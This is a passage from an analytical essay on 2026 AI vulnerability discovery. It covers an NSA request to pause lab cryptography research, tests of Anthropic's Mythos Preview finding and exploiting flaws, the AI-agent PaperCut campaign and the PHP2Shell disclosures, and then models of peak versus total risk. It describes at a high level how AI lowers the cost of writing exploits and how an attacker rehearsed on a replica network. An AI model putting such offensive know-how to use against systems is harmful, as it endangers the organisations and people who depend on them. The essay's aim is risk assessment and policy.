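The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA had made the request some weeks earlier. In their December 5 statement, the companies do not mention a pause, and they defend testing models for cryptographic ability as a way to give defenders time.

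Reuters went further on December 6. Its sources said that Anthropic had held back such work since October and Google since November, and that OpenAI had paused too (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei found it unclear whether all the labs had complied. The accounts are compatible if the labs still test their models but no longer develop the attacks, though nobody has confirmed that.

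The NSA is also considering permanent rules, according to the same Reuters report. People doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry would need security clearances, commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses with AI, and the agency would see significant findings first. This resembles the voluntary review of 1981, but with more compulsion. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 7 that industry leaders and independent experts object that controls on research would harm national security.

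Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure, including time to prepare defences, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography earned trust through open attempts to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

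How much a pause achieves depends on how soon others would find the same weaknesses. The sixteen-year gap in the case of differential cryptanalysis suggests that a pause could gain a lot of time. The 2026 evidence suggests it would gain less, since two companies separately found weaknesses within months. But both have exceptionally strong models, so their results are less informative about how soon a laboratory with weaker ones would succeed. A pause would also leave less for spies to steal, and VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials fear China could take the labs' work.

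In Mosca's terms, postponing the break by a year helps as much as migrating a year sooner. Research can bring both dates forward, because news of a weakness makes people migrate faster. Suppose continued research moves the break in the hospital example from year 12 to year 10. If the news also gets the hospital to migrate in one year instead of five, its exposed traffic falls from 3 years' worth to 1. If the hospital still needs five years, its exposed traffic rises to 5 years' worth. Continued research can therefore protect those who migrate quickly while increasing the exposure of those who can't.

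The NSA has conflicting interests, as it did in the 1970s. Seeing new attacks first would help the agency warn American users, but it could also use them to read foreign messages before anyone fixed the weakness. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, but Soghoian thinks that process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

The case for pausing research on attacks is also stronger for the older algorithms than for the post-quantum standards. Now that the government has told people to abandon the older algorithms, a better attack on them would help defenders do little more than decide what to replace first. An attack on a post-quantum standard would be far more useful to defenders, because users are about to move to those standards and can still change their plans. A pause on all cryptographic research would stop both kinds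 of work, and a flaw in the new standards would do much less damage if it were found in 2027 than in 2035, when most of the internet may depend on them.

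## What have AI vulnerability finders done to risk so far?

In April 2026 Anthropic, which had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK, forecast that AI would make software riskier before making it safer. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders will use them to fix bugs before new code ships. They add that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI developers release such models carelessly, and that "the transitional period may be tumultuous regardless". Nine days later, in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Francis deSouza (2026), chief operating officer of Google Cloud, similarly forecast that code would become harder to exploit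 than ever after a "critical window of risk".

Carlini and colleagues cite fuzzers as their precedent, but the record of fuzzing is better evidence for the later gain than for any estimate of the early harm. Mythos Preview can also write an exploit for a bug it finds, while a fuzzer only makes the program fail.

### The tests behind the forecast

In the main test, the researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet. They asked the model to find a vulnerability and left it to read the code, run the program and check its guesses. To keep many copies of the model from finding the same flaw, they gave each copy a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed each report and discarded the trivial ones.

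The oldest flaw they found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, the system whose falling flaw count Ozment and Schechter had measured. It let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the data that another computer has confirmed receiving. If an attacker sent a confirmation numbered about two billion away from the valid range, the arithmetic overflowed, and the code treated one number as both too low and too high. It then deleted the only entry in the list and tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

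Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The flaw appears only when a video frame contains 65,536 slices, far more than the handful in ordinary video. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

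They also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 |
| Less serious crashes, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source code | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Programs fully taken over in the same open-source test | 0 | 10 |

The number of crashes a little more than doubled, while the number of Firefox exploits rose about ninetyfold. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but that reassurance was soon out of date. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running on its own, which is easier to exploit than a whole browser. In a separate case, though, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to break out of a browser's protective layers.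 Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

These tests support the first half of the forecast by showing that a model can make attacks much cheaper. They cannot show that defenders will eventually gain more than attackers, because that depends on how many of the flaws people repair.

When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. This was partly because maintainers were slow, and partly because Anthropic had people check the most serious findings before reporting them, to avoid sending maintainers thousands of unchecked reports. In 89 percent of 198 such checks, the reviewers gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. Anthropic promises to publish details of certain flaws within 135 days of reporting them, but the 135 days begin only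 after someone has checked the finding and reported it.

### What defenders have repaired

Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

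By late July, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through the project, but only 126 had led to published entries in the CVE catalogue, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). The number of entries can be lower than the number of repairs, because one entry can cover several repairs and some repairs never get one. Mozilla alone repaired 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found. However, some of the 23,000 findings may not be real or serious. The number of repairs is therefore probably well above 126 and well below 23,000, which is too wide a range to show how much safer the software has become.

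In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, repeated searches find fewer and fewer flaws, provided that programmers add new ones slowly. Searches of Firefox don't show this decline yet. Opus 4.6 produced 112 confirmed bug reports for Firefox, and Mythos Preview later found 271 flaws. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since not every bug is a vulnerability, but the earlier search clearly missed many flaws. The later search also used a much stronger model, so its higher count doesn't mean that the number of flaws was growing. Chauvin's estimate that few severe flaws remain for later models to find still needs to be tested by having an even stronger model search the same code.

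### More attacks, mostly on a small number of flaws

The broadest evidence of a rise comes from Google's threat intelligence group. In September, Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives most of the monthly figures, and Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026) adds the January total for disclosures.

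| Flaws per month | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosures | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| High-risk disclosures | 131 (January 2026) | 350 (August 2026) |
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 10.5 (2025 average) | 18 (January to August 2026 average) |
| Zero-days that attackers exploited | 8 (2025 average) | 11 (January to August 2026 average) |

The doubling of disclosures is weak evidence of greater danger on its own, because defenders may have just repaired a disclosed flaw. Disclosures also depend on when vendors publish, and Google traced many of them to a few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. The number of exploited flaws is a better measure of danger. Google counted 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

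Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, rather than to a flood of new zero-days. Attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program before and after a patch than to search for unknown flaws. For example, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and defenders publicised the flaw in February. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had joined in within a week. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines. In this case, the attackers used information from a well-meaning search.

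That explanation gives zero-days too little weight. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, we would expect 60 in eight months, whereas an average of 11 a month gives about 88. If attacks on different flaws were independent, such a count would typically vary by about 8, so a difference of 28 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two Google counts are compatible, zero-days and flaws that already had a patch each account for about half of the increase in exploited flaws. The patched group grew faster in relative terms, from about 3 a month to about 7.

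Attackers have also begun to use AI to produce zero-day exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first one Google has found that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

None of these figures shows how much of the increase AI caused. Averages for January to August don't show whether the rise began before or after April, and Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. Defenders also use AI to look for attacks as well as flaws, and better detection would raise the count. Attackers were already getting faster before 2026, so some increase would probably have happened anyway.

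### The PaperCut attack

A count of exploited flaws can also miss the main effect of AI, which may be that attackers reach more victims with each flaw. In August 2026, an attacker used only two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, to breach 395 organisations, according to Markovic (2026), *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*.

The security company GreyNoise, which runs decoy machines that record attacks, had been watching one of the attacker's internet addresses since July. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes the attacker as a probable Russian speaker who used AI for most stages of the work. The attacker built a private copy of a typical victim's network, including the vulnerable program and a server that manages user accounts, and practised on it until the exploit could run commands and steal passwords. Meanwhile, the attacker used an internet scanning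 service to compile a list of targets. The AI agents then attacked real organisations, at one point breaching 11 in 26 seconds.

Educational organisations were hit hardest, with nearly half of the 440 compromised servers, according to *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026). This fits Chauvin's warning about small organisations that used to be unattractive targets. But criminals automated attacks on many victims long before they had AI agents, so the number of victims alone does not show what the agents added. The clearer change is that one attacker went from building an exploit to running a worldwide campaign within hours.

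Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) describes a wider shift towards attacks of this kind. Google sells defences against them, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the trend, but the PaperCut attacks had real victims.

### PHP2Shell

In August 2026, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project called Patch the Planet, found two serious flaws in PHP. About 70 percent of the websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. Together the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take over a server without a password. The researchers and PHP's developers planned to disclose the flaws and release a patch on October 21, but somebody leaked information about them on an internet forum the day before. One of Amazon's decoy servers had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation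 Attempt Detected by Amazon Four Days Before Vulnerability Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026).

Amazon could not determine how this attacker knew about the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real website. The attacker probably either learned about the flaws from someone involved in the repair or found them independently. In the first case, the defenders' search created the danger. In the second, the danger was coming anyway, and the search gave defenders a patch only days after the first known attempt. The flaws had existed in PHP for more than a decade, yet the first known attempt came while defenders were preparing the patch. That timing suggests a leak, although attackers with the same new AI tools could also have found the flaws at about the same time.

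Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Amazon described the flaws as broadly exploited. But *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on October 22 that none of the attempts had worked yet. Companies that monitor attacks often call an attempt "exploitation" whether or not it succeeds, so reports of millions of attempts and of no confirmed break-ins can both be accurate.

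By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts on its decoys from October 21 to 28 and two successes, both from the same address on October 28. That is about one success per 100,000 attempts, though many attempts may have hit decoys that were not running a vulnerable version. Also on October 28, Cybernews' *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported a real break-in involving 24 firewalls in four countries, in which hackers linked to China used the flaw to turn firewalls into back doors.

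The damage known by late October was therefore much smaller than one would expect from the number of attempts. The flaws were hard to exploit, and many defenders patched within days, but it is unclear from the available figures which did more to limit the damage. Defending systems also caused disruption. French public bodies, the University of Vienna and the Dutch government's own cybersecurity centre took websites offline while they prepared and installed the patch, and Japanese banks also went offline.

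How the risk changes later depends on which version of PHP a site runs. Sites on version 8.2 or later can install an official patch that permanently removes two old and dangerous flaws. Sites on version 8.1 or earlier will not receive a patch, and they will remain at higher risk until their owners upgrade to a newer version, because attackers now know about flaws that had gone unnoticed.

### Evidence that the rise is small

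In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for all flaws. Only one of the 126 published Glasswing flaws was known to have been attacked. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that, so far, AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the software's makers do.

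The finding is good evidence against the fear that attackers would exploit a large share of the flaws AI uncovers. It is weaker evidence about total risk, because if AI doubles the number of published flaws and attackers still exploit 1.3 percent of them, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Some of the flaws were only weeks old when VulnCheck stopped counting, and attackers often take months to start using a flaw. The sample includes only reported flaws, so it omits any that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

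VulnCheck also found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. Garrity described this as steady, even though the number of published flaws was growing. This seems to conflict with Google's two-thirds increase. Timing may explain part of the difference, since VulnCheck's count ended in June and Google's included July and August, the only months with more than 10,000 disclosures. VulnCheck's count is also about 33 flaws a month, nearly twice Google's figure, so it probably includes many attacks that Google's does not. A rise in the attacks Google tracks could therefore be hard to see in VulnCheck's larger total.

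People have long made alarming forecasts about cyber conflict. A March 2026 article in *International Security* argued that the revolution many had predicted has not happened. That is a reason to distrust predictions of sudden collapse, but the article came out before Mythos Preview, the PaperCut attack and PHP2Shell.

### Where on the path are we?

Risk from software flaws has probably risen during 2026, noticeably but far from catastrophically. The increase in Google's figures, the PaperCut attack and the rapid reuse of disclosed flaws all suggest a rise, though VulnCheck's results make a very large one unlikely, at least up to the end of June. Defenders have repaired hundreds of flaws and may have repaired many more, but none of the figures shows a fall in attacks yet. The evidence fits the start of a temporary rise and the start of a lasting one equally well.

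An open letter in August 2026 warned that defenders have limited time to act. Where attackers exploit known flaws, much of that time has already passed, since the PaperCut attacker needed only hours. Defenders may still have an advantage in finding unknown flaws, because they got the strongest models first. That advantage shrinks as other developers catch up, and it helps only if defenders have written and installed patches by then.

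### What would show that risk had started to fall?

The number of disclosed flaws will not show it, because that number also depends on how hard people look.

Repeated searches of the same program with the same model and budget would be more useful. Suppose a model finds 40 flaws in a browser, the developers repair them all, and six months later the same model finds 12. The drop suggests progress, though some of the 12 may be in code written since the first search. Tracing each flaw to the date it entered the program, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, would show whether the old flaws are running out and how quickly programmers are adding new ones.

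Two different tools can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain. If one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the second tool has found half of what the first one found. If the searches are independent, the second tool has probably found about half of all the flaws, so the total is about 100. Together the tools have found 80, which leaves about 20. This estimate is too low if both tools tend to find the same easy flaws, as AI models with similar training may. Even so, a steady fall in the estimate would be better evidence that risk has fallen than a long list of repairs.

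If defenders are using up the supply of unknown flaws, the number of exploited zero-days should fall before the other attack figures. Attacks on patched flaws would fall later, because they depend on how quickly people install patches. A single month with few exploited zero-days is weak evidence, because even if the true average is still 11 a month, chance alone will produce a month with seven or fewer about one time in seven. A full year with clearly fewer than the 90 exploited in 2025 would be much stronger evidence, as long as investigators were looking just as hard.

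Fewer exploited flaws would not guarantee fewer victims, since a single campaign like the one against PaperCut can hit hundreds of organisations. The most direct measure would be the share of organisations broken into each year, in a fixed sample that includes schools, hospitals and small firms as well as security companies' customers. The data should include how each intruder got in, because deception and stolen passwords could keep that share high even as software became safer.

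## Should a decision follow total risk or peak risk?

Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether to deploy a capability. The capability might raise the highest risk people face at any one time while lowering the chance that a disaster ever happens. Someone who judges by peak risk would then withhold it, while someone who judges by total risk would deploy it.

In this invented example, the harm is irreversible and can happen only once. If the developer withholds the capability, the hazard rate is 1 percent a year for 30 years. If the developer deploys it, the rate is 5 percent a year for 2 years, then 0.2 percent a year for 28 years.

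| | Withhold | Deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Peak risk | 1 percent a year | 5 percent a year |
| Total risk | 30 × 0.01 = 0.30 | 2 × 0.05 + 28 × 0.002 = 0.156 |
| Chance of escaping the harm | 74.1 percent | 85.6 percent |
| Expected years before the harm, out of 30 | 25.9 | 26.5 |

The chance of escape is e^(−H), where H is total risk, so the order of the years makes no difference. The chance of escape would still be 85.6 percent if the two dangerous years came in the middle or at the end, or if the hazard rate were 15.6 percent for one year and zero afterwards, even though that peak is three times as high. If all that matters is whether the catastrophe happens by year 30, the peak is irrelevant once we know the total. Relatedly, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, people who see the hazard rate rise may wrongly conclude that long-term survival has become less likely.

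### The break-even date

By the end of year 2, total risk is 0.10 with deployment and 0.02 without it, so deployment has added 0.08. Each later year recovers 0.008, because annual risk is 1 percent without deployment and 0.2 percent with it. Deployment therefore takes another ten years to break even, at year 12. A planner who looks only ten years ahead would compare an 89.0 percent chance of escape with deployment to 90.5 percent without it, and would withhold the capability. A government facing an election in three years would see most of the added risk and little of the later reduction.

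Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects to judging policies by cumulative risk over a long horizon, because people today can do far more about risk in their own century than in distant ones. A small change in cumulative risk can also require a huge change in the risk in every period. For example, for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving another billion years, extinction risk must be no more than about two in a million per century. Many of the writers Thorstad criticises put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

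A similar problem arises even over 30 years, because the developer controls the release but the low hazard rate afterwards depends on other people repairing and updating their systems for 28 years. Deployment has the lower total at year 30 only if the hazard rate over those 28 years averages less than (0.30 − 0.10)/28, or about 0.71 percent a year.

### Why the date of the harm still matters

People usually care about how many years they have before a catastrophe, as well as whether one happens. The expected number of years enjoyed is the area under the survival curve, e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total risk up to year t. This area is (1 − e^(−0.30))/0.01, or 25.9 years, if the capability is withheld, and 26.5 years if it is deployed.

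Deployment therefore raises the chance of escape by more than 11 percentage points but adds only about 0.6 years to the expected number. The extra danger comes at the start, when a catastrophe would eliminate nearly all of the 30 years, while much of the danger that deployment removes comes late. If the two dangerous years came last, total risk would be unchanged but the expected number of years would rise to 29.0.

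Deployment does not break even in expected years until about year 23.5. From year 12 onwards, society is more likely to have escaped with deployment than with withholding, but that advantage first has to make up for the years lost earlier. Stopping the count at year 30 also leaves out most of the benefit. If a society that escapes then has another 100 safe years, the expected totals are 100 years with withholding and 112 with deployment.

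### What discounting does

Discounting gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the UK guidance for appraising public projects, sets a rate of 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years, so a benefit in year 30 counts for about 36 percent of the same benefit today. The rate includes 0.5 percent for impatience, 1 percent for catastrophic risk and 2 percent for rising incomes, since people are expected to be richer later and to gain less from an extra pound. The rate for health benefits is 1.5 percent. It leaves out the 2 percent for rising incomes because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer.

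| Discount rate | Discounted years, withhold | Discounted years, deploy | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.92 | 26.54 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 percent | 21.11 | 21.44 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 percent | 16.46 | 16.55 | 0.09 |
| 5 percent | 13.91 | 13.89 | −0.03 |

The choice flips at a discount rate of about 4.6 percent. If both hazard rates continue indefinitely and we count every later year, it flips at about 8.5 percent, so the 30-year cut-off accounts for much of the difference.

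A constant hazard rate of 1 percent has the same effect on expected years as an extra discount rate of 1 percent. HM Treasury's discount rate includes a 1 percent allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out. An analyst who models a catastrophe explicitly, as here, and then applies the full rate may count the same danger twice. Without the allowance, the rate for years of life is 0.5 percent, and deployment's advantage is 0.51 years.

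Including the risk of catastrophe in the discount rate can also weaken the case for preventing it. A UK government policy paper explains that a high allowance for this risk implies society should consume more in the near term. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a similar result for purely selfish people, whose discount rate is the sum of their own death rate and the rate of human extinction because they do not care which one ends their lives. The more likely they think extinction is, the less weight they give to the future, including the years that a safety measure might save.

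*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends lowering the standard discount rate to 3 percent and using 1.5 percent for projects that protect society in its worst moments, such as pandemic preparedness. Defences against a nationwide cyberattack might qualify for the 1.5 percent rate on the same reasoning, which would give their later benefits more weight.

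### Damage that grows faster than the number of attacks

Many harms can recur, and the damage they do may depend on how many happen at about the same time. Suppose 100 banks each face the hazard rates in the example and recover quickly from any break-in. Withholding leads to an average of one break-in a year. Deployment leads to an average of five a year for two years, then one every five years. Over 30 years, the expected total is 30 break-ins with withholding and 15.6 with deployment, so deployment is better if every break-in does the same damage.

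But five break-ins in a year could do more than five times the damage of one, for example if customers of unaffected banks start withdrawing their money too. Suppose the damage in a year is proportional to the square of the hazard rate, and a year at 1 percent results in one unit of damage. Withholding then results in 30 × 1² = 30 units and deployment in 2 × 5² + 28 × 0.2² = 51.1, so withholding now ranks better. The first two years account for 50 of deployment's 51.1 units.

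Damage has to grow much faster than the number of attacks for this to happen. If it grows with the hazard rate to the power 1.5, deployment scores about 25 and is still the better option. The ranking flips at a power of about 1.64. In all these cases the right measure is still a total over the 30 years, but of damage rather than hazard.

### Limited capacity for repair and emergencies

Hospitals show how damage can grow steeply as a system fills up. A task force at the US cybersecurity agency CISA estimated this effect in *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021). If 75 percent of the country's intensive-care beds were in use, they estimated that 12,000 additional excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) would follow within two weeks. Above 100 percent, the estimate was 80,000. By these estimates,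 twelve weeks at 75 percent would lead to fewer deaths than two weeks above 100 percent.

Full beds did not directly cause all these deaths. High occupancy was also a sign of reduced services and of people staying away from hospitals. But *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* studied 8,516 COVID-19 patients in 88 US veterans' hospitals and found that patients treated in intensive care at peak demand had nearly twice the risk of death of those treated when demand was low.

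Repair teams can be overloaded in the same way. Suppose specialists can restore two of the 100 banks a year. If the capability is withheld, they can keep up on average. If it is deployed, three more banks a year need help than the specialists can restore, so six are waiting by the end of year 2. The queue then takes another 3.3 years to clear, and the banks spend a combined 16 years waiting. If the specialists could restore five banks a year, there would be no queue on average, even though the hazard rate would peak at the same level. Adding repair capacity can therefore be an alternative to lowering the peak.

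### Thresholds

Some systems change abruptly when pressure on them passes a threshold. If a government would respond to a national blackout with military force, a single day of attacks severe enough to cause one could start a war. In that case only peak risk matters, because a quick return to normal would come too late to prevent the war.

Other systems respond slowly and can survive a brief excess. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived an approximate condition for avoiding the change:

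d × R × t² ≤ 16.

R is the largest excess over the threshold, t is the time spent above it, and d depends on how quickly the system responds. A simple model of the Indian summer monsoon illustrates the condition. In the model, the monsoon shuts down if the region reflects more than about 0.53 of the sunlight it receives. The monsoon survived an excess of 0.02 that lasted 11 units of model time, but not an excess of 0.03 that lasted 13.3.

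Because the time is squared, a system that spends twice as long above its threshold can tolerate only a quarter of the excess. Neither the peak nor the area above the threshold is enough to predict the outcome. If the curves have the same shape, an excess of 0.02 for 10 units of time covers the same area as an excess of 0.01 for 20 units, but R × t² is twice as large for the second. Lowering a peak by spreading it over a longer period can therefore make the change more likely.

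The condition assumes that the pressure changes slowly and smoothly. With random shocks, a system can change even if the pressure never reaches the threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) applies a similar analysis to models of linked systems, including the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. In these models, whether a temporary excess is safe also depends on how strongly the systems affect each other and how much their speeds differ. These are models of physical systems, and it would take separate evidence to show that bank runs or military crises behave the same way.

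### Overshoot in climate policy

Climate policy takes into account both the peak and the duration of warming. Under the Paris Agreement, governments aim to limit global warming to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers a temporary overshoot inevitable, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). On the lowest path UNEP considers possible, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C mid-century and then declines. That path requires emissions to fall by 45 percent from 2025 to 2035, but countries' current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent.

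At the COP30 climate conference, governments resolved to limit "both the magnitude and the duration of any temperature overshoot", as quoted in a COP Universities Alliance submission to the UN. According to the research organisation WRI, this was the first COP decision to acknowledge that an overshoot was likely. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) reports UNEP's reasoning that risks increase with every additional fraction of a degree and every additional year above 1.5°C.

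Average warming over the century would be a poor guide because some of the damage is permanent. Health Policy Watch reports UNEP's warning that extinct species will not return and that sea levels will keep rising even if temperatures fall. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes a simplified model in which a temporary overshoot raises the risk of crossing a climate threshold by up to 72 percent. In the model, the overshoot also makes damaging cascades, in which one change triggers others, about three times as likely. Both risks rise even if the temperature eventually settles within the Paris range.

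A temperature overshoot is only partly comparable to deploying a capability, because the overshoot does nothing to cause the later cooling, which depends on cutting emissions and removing carbon dioxide from the air. A flaw-finding tool may produce the repairs that later make people safer, so there may be a benefit to weigh against its peak risk. It can still make sense to limit both total and peak risk for such a tool. Medicine and nuclear safety have rules of this kind, and some of the proposals Gan examines would cap the monthly hazard of an AI catastrophe.

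### Are the people harmed the people protected later?

Total risk can look good even when one group bears the danger and another gets the benefit. Suppose each of 1,000 people separately faces the hazard rates in the example and can suffer the harm once.

| People harmed | Withhold | Deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 20 | 95 |
| Years 3 to 30 | 239 | 49 |
| All 30 years | 259 | 144 |

Deployment harms 115 fewer people overall but 75 more in the first two years, and those 75 may gain nothing from the later safety. Even before anyone knows who will be harmed, some people can expect to be worse off under deployment. A person of about 80 may have a 5 percent chance of dying from other causes within a year, and that chance rises with age. It reduces the value of later years just as a discount rate does, and it is above the 4.6 percent rate at which withholding becomes the better choice.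 This person can therefore expect more years free of the harm if the developer withholds the capability, while a 20-year-old can expect more if the developer deploys it.

The people most at risk during a peak are often the least protected. French and colleagues report that the effects of strained hospitals in 2020 fell more heavily on working-age adults from marginalised communities. PBS reports that worsening warming harms the poor most, and Bill Hare of Climate Analytics (2026) expects an overshoot to do particular harm in the least developed countries and small island states.

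Defenders of deployment can reply that withholding, in the example, leads to 190 more people being harmed after year 2, and that these people matter as much as the early victims even though nobody can identify them yet. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) shows how the losses from waiting can fall on particular generations. In its model of a one-year pause in science, people who die before the effects arrive lose nothing, while people born afterwards live their whole lives with less advanced medicine.

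This reply is weaker if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, as many people believe. A developer who releases an attack tool contributes to the early break-ins, whereas one who withholds it has not helped the attackers who commit the later ones. We can't determine how much that difference matters by counting victims.

Another reply is to give the early victims more weight. Deployment stops being the better choice if harm to an early victim counts about 2.5 times (190/75) as much as harm to a later one. That weight is not extreme. Freeman and Groom note that the UK guidance uses an inequality-aversion value of 1.3 for its welfare weights. At that value, a pound lost by someone on half the typical income counts 2^1.3, or about 2.5, times as much as a pound lost by someone on the typical income. The two options would therefore come out almost equal if the harm is a financial loss,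 the early victims have half the typical income and the later victims have the typical income.

A developer or government could also reduce the unfairness by protecting the most exposed people first, or by using some of the later gains to compensate them for their losses. Compensation would answer much of the objection when the loss is stolen money, provided the victims receive the payments. It cannot repay someone who has died, and it does not give people a say in whether to take the risk.

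Fairness is easier to judge if decision-makers can see who is affected and when. Freeman and Groom recommend that projects spanning generations report undiscounted benefits and costs over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. HM Treasury asks for a second calculation without the allowance for impatience when a project has effects beyond 50 years. It cites the Stern Review's conclusion that such impatience is ethically indefensible for large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. A developer considering a release could similarly publish the expected harm to each group in each period alongside the total.

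### Matching the measure to the harm

| Type of harm | Measure to use | Better choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One irreversible catastrophe, where only escape by year 30 matters | Total risk | Deploy |
| One irreversible catastrophe, where the years before it also matter | Expected years, discounted if appropriate | Deploy, unless the discount rate is above about 4.6 percent |
| Repeated harms that each do the same damage | Expected number of harms | Deploy |
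| Harms whose damage grows faster than their number | Total damage, worked out year by year | Withhold, if damage grows with the square of the hazard rate |
| Harms that can overwhelm repair or emergency services | Size and duration of the excess over capacity, plus the direct damage | Depends on how costly the delays are |
| A threshold that triggers a cascade or war at once | Peak risk | Withhold, if the threshold lies between the two peaks |
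| A threshold that a system can exceed briefly | Largest excess times the square of the time above the threshold | Depends on the threshold and how quickly the system responds |
| Harms that fall on different people at different times | A separate risk path for each group | Depends on the weight given to each group and on any compensation |

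## How do medicine and nuclear safety handle a temporary rise in risk?

Doctors and nuclear engineers often accept more danger for a while to make people safer later. They have had to decide how much weight to give the early danger with lives at stake, and some of their methods are precise enough to copy.

### Bernoulli's calculation

In the eighteenth century, doctors could protect children from smallpox by infecting them with material from a patient's pustule. This inoculation usually caused a mild illness and lifelong immunity, but it killed some recipients. In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli presented a calculation to the Academy of Sciences in Paris to show that the risk was worth taking. Bernoulli and Blower's *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (2004) contains an abridged translation with a modern commentary.

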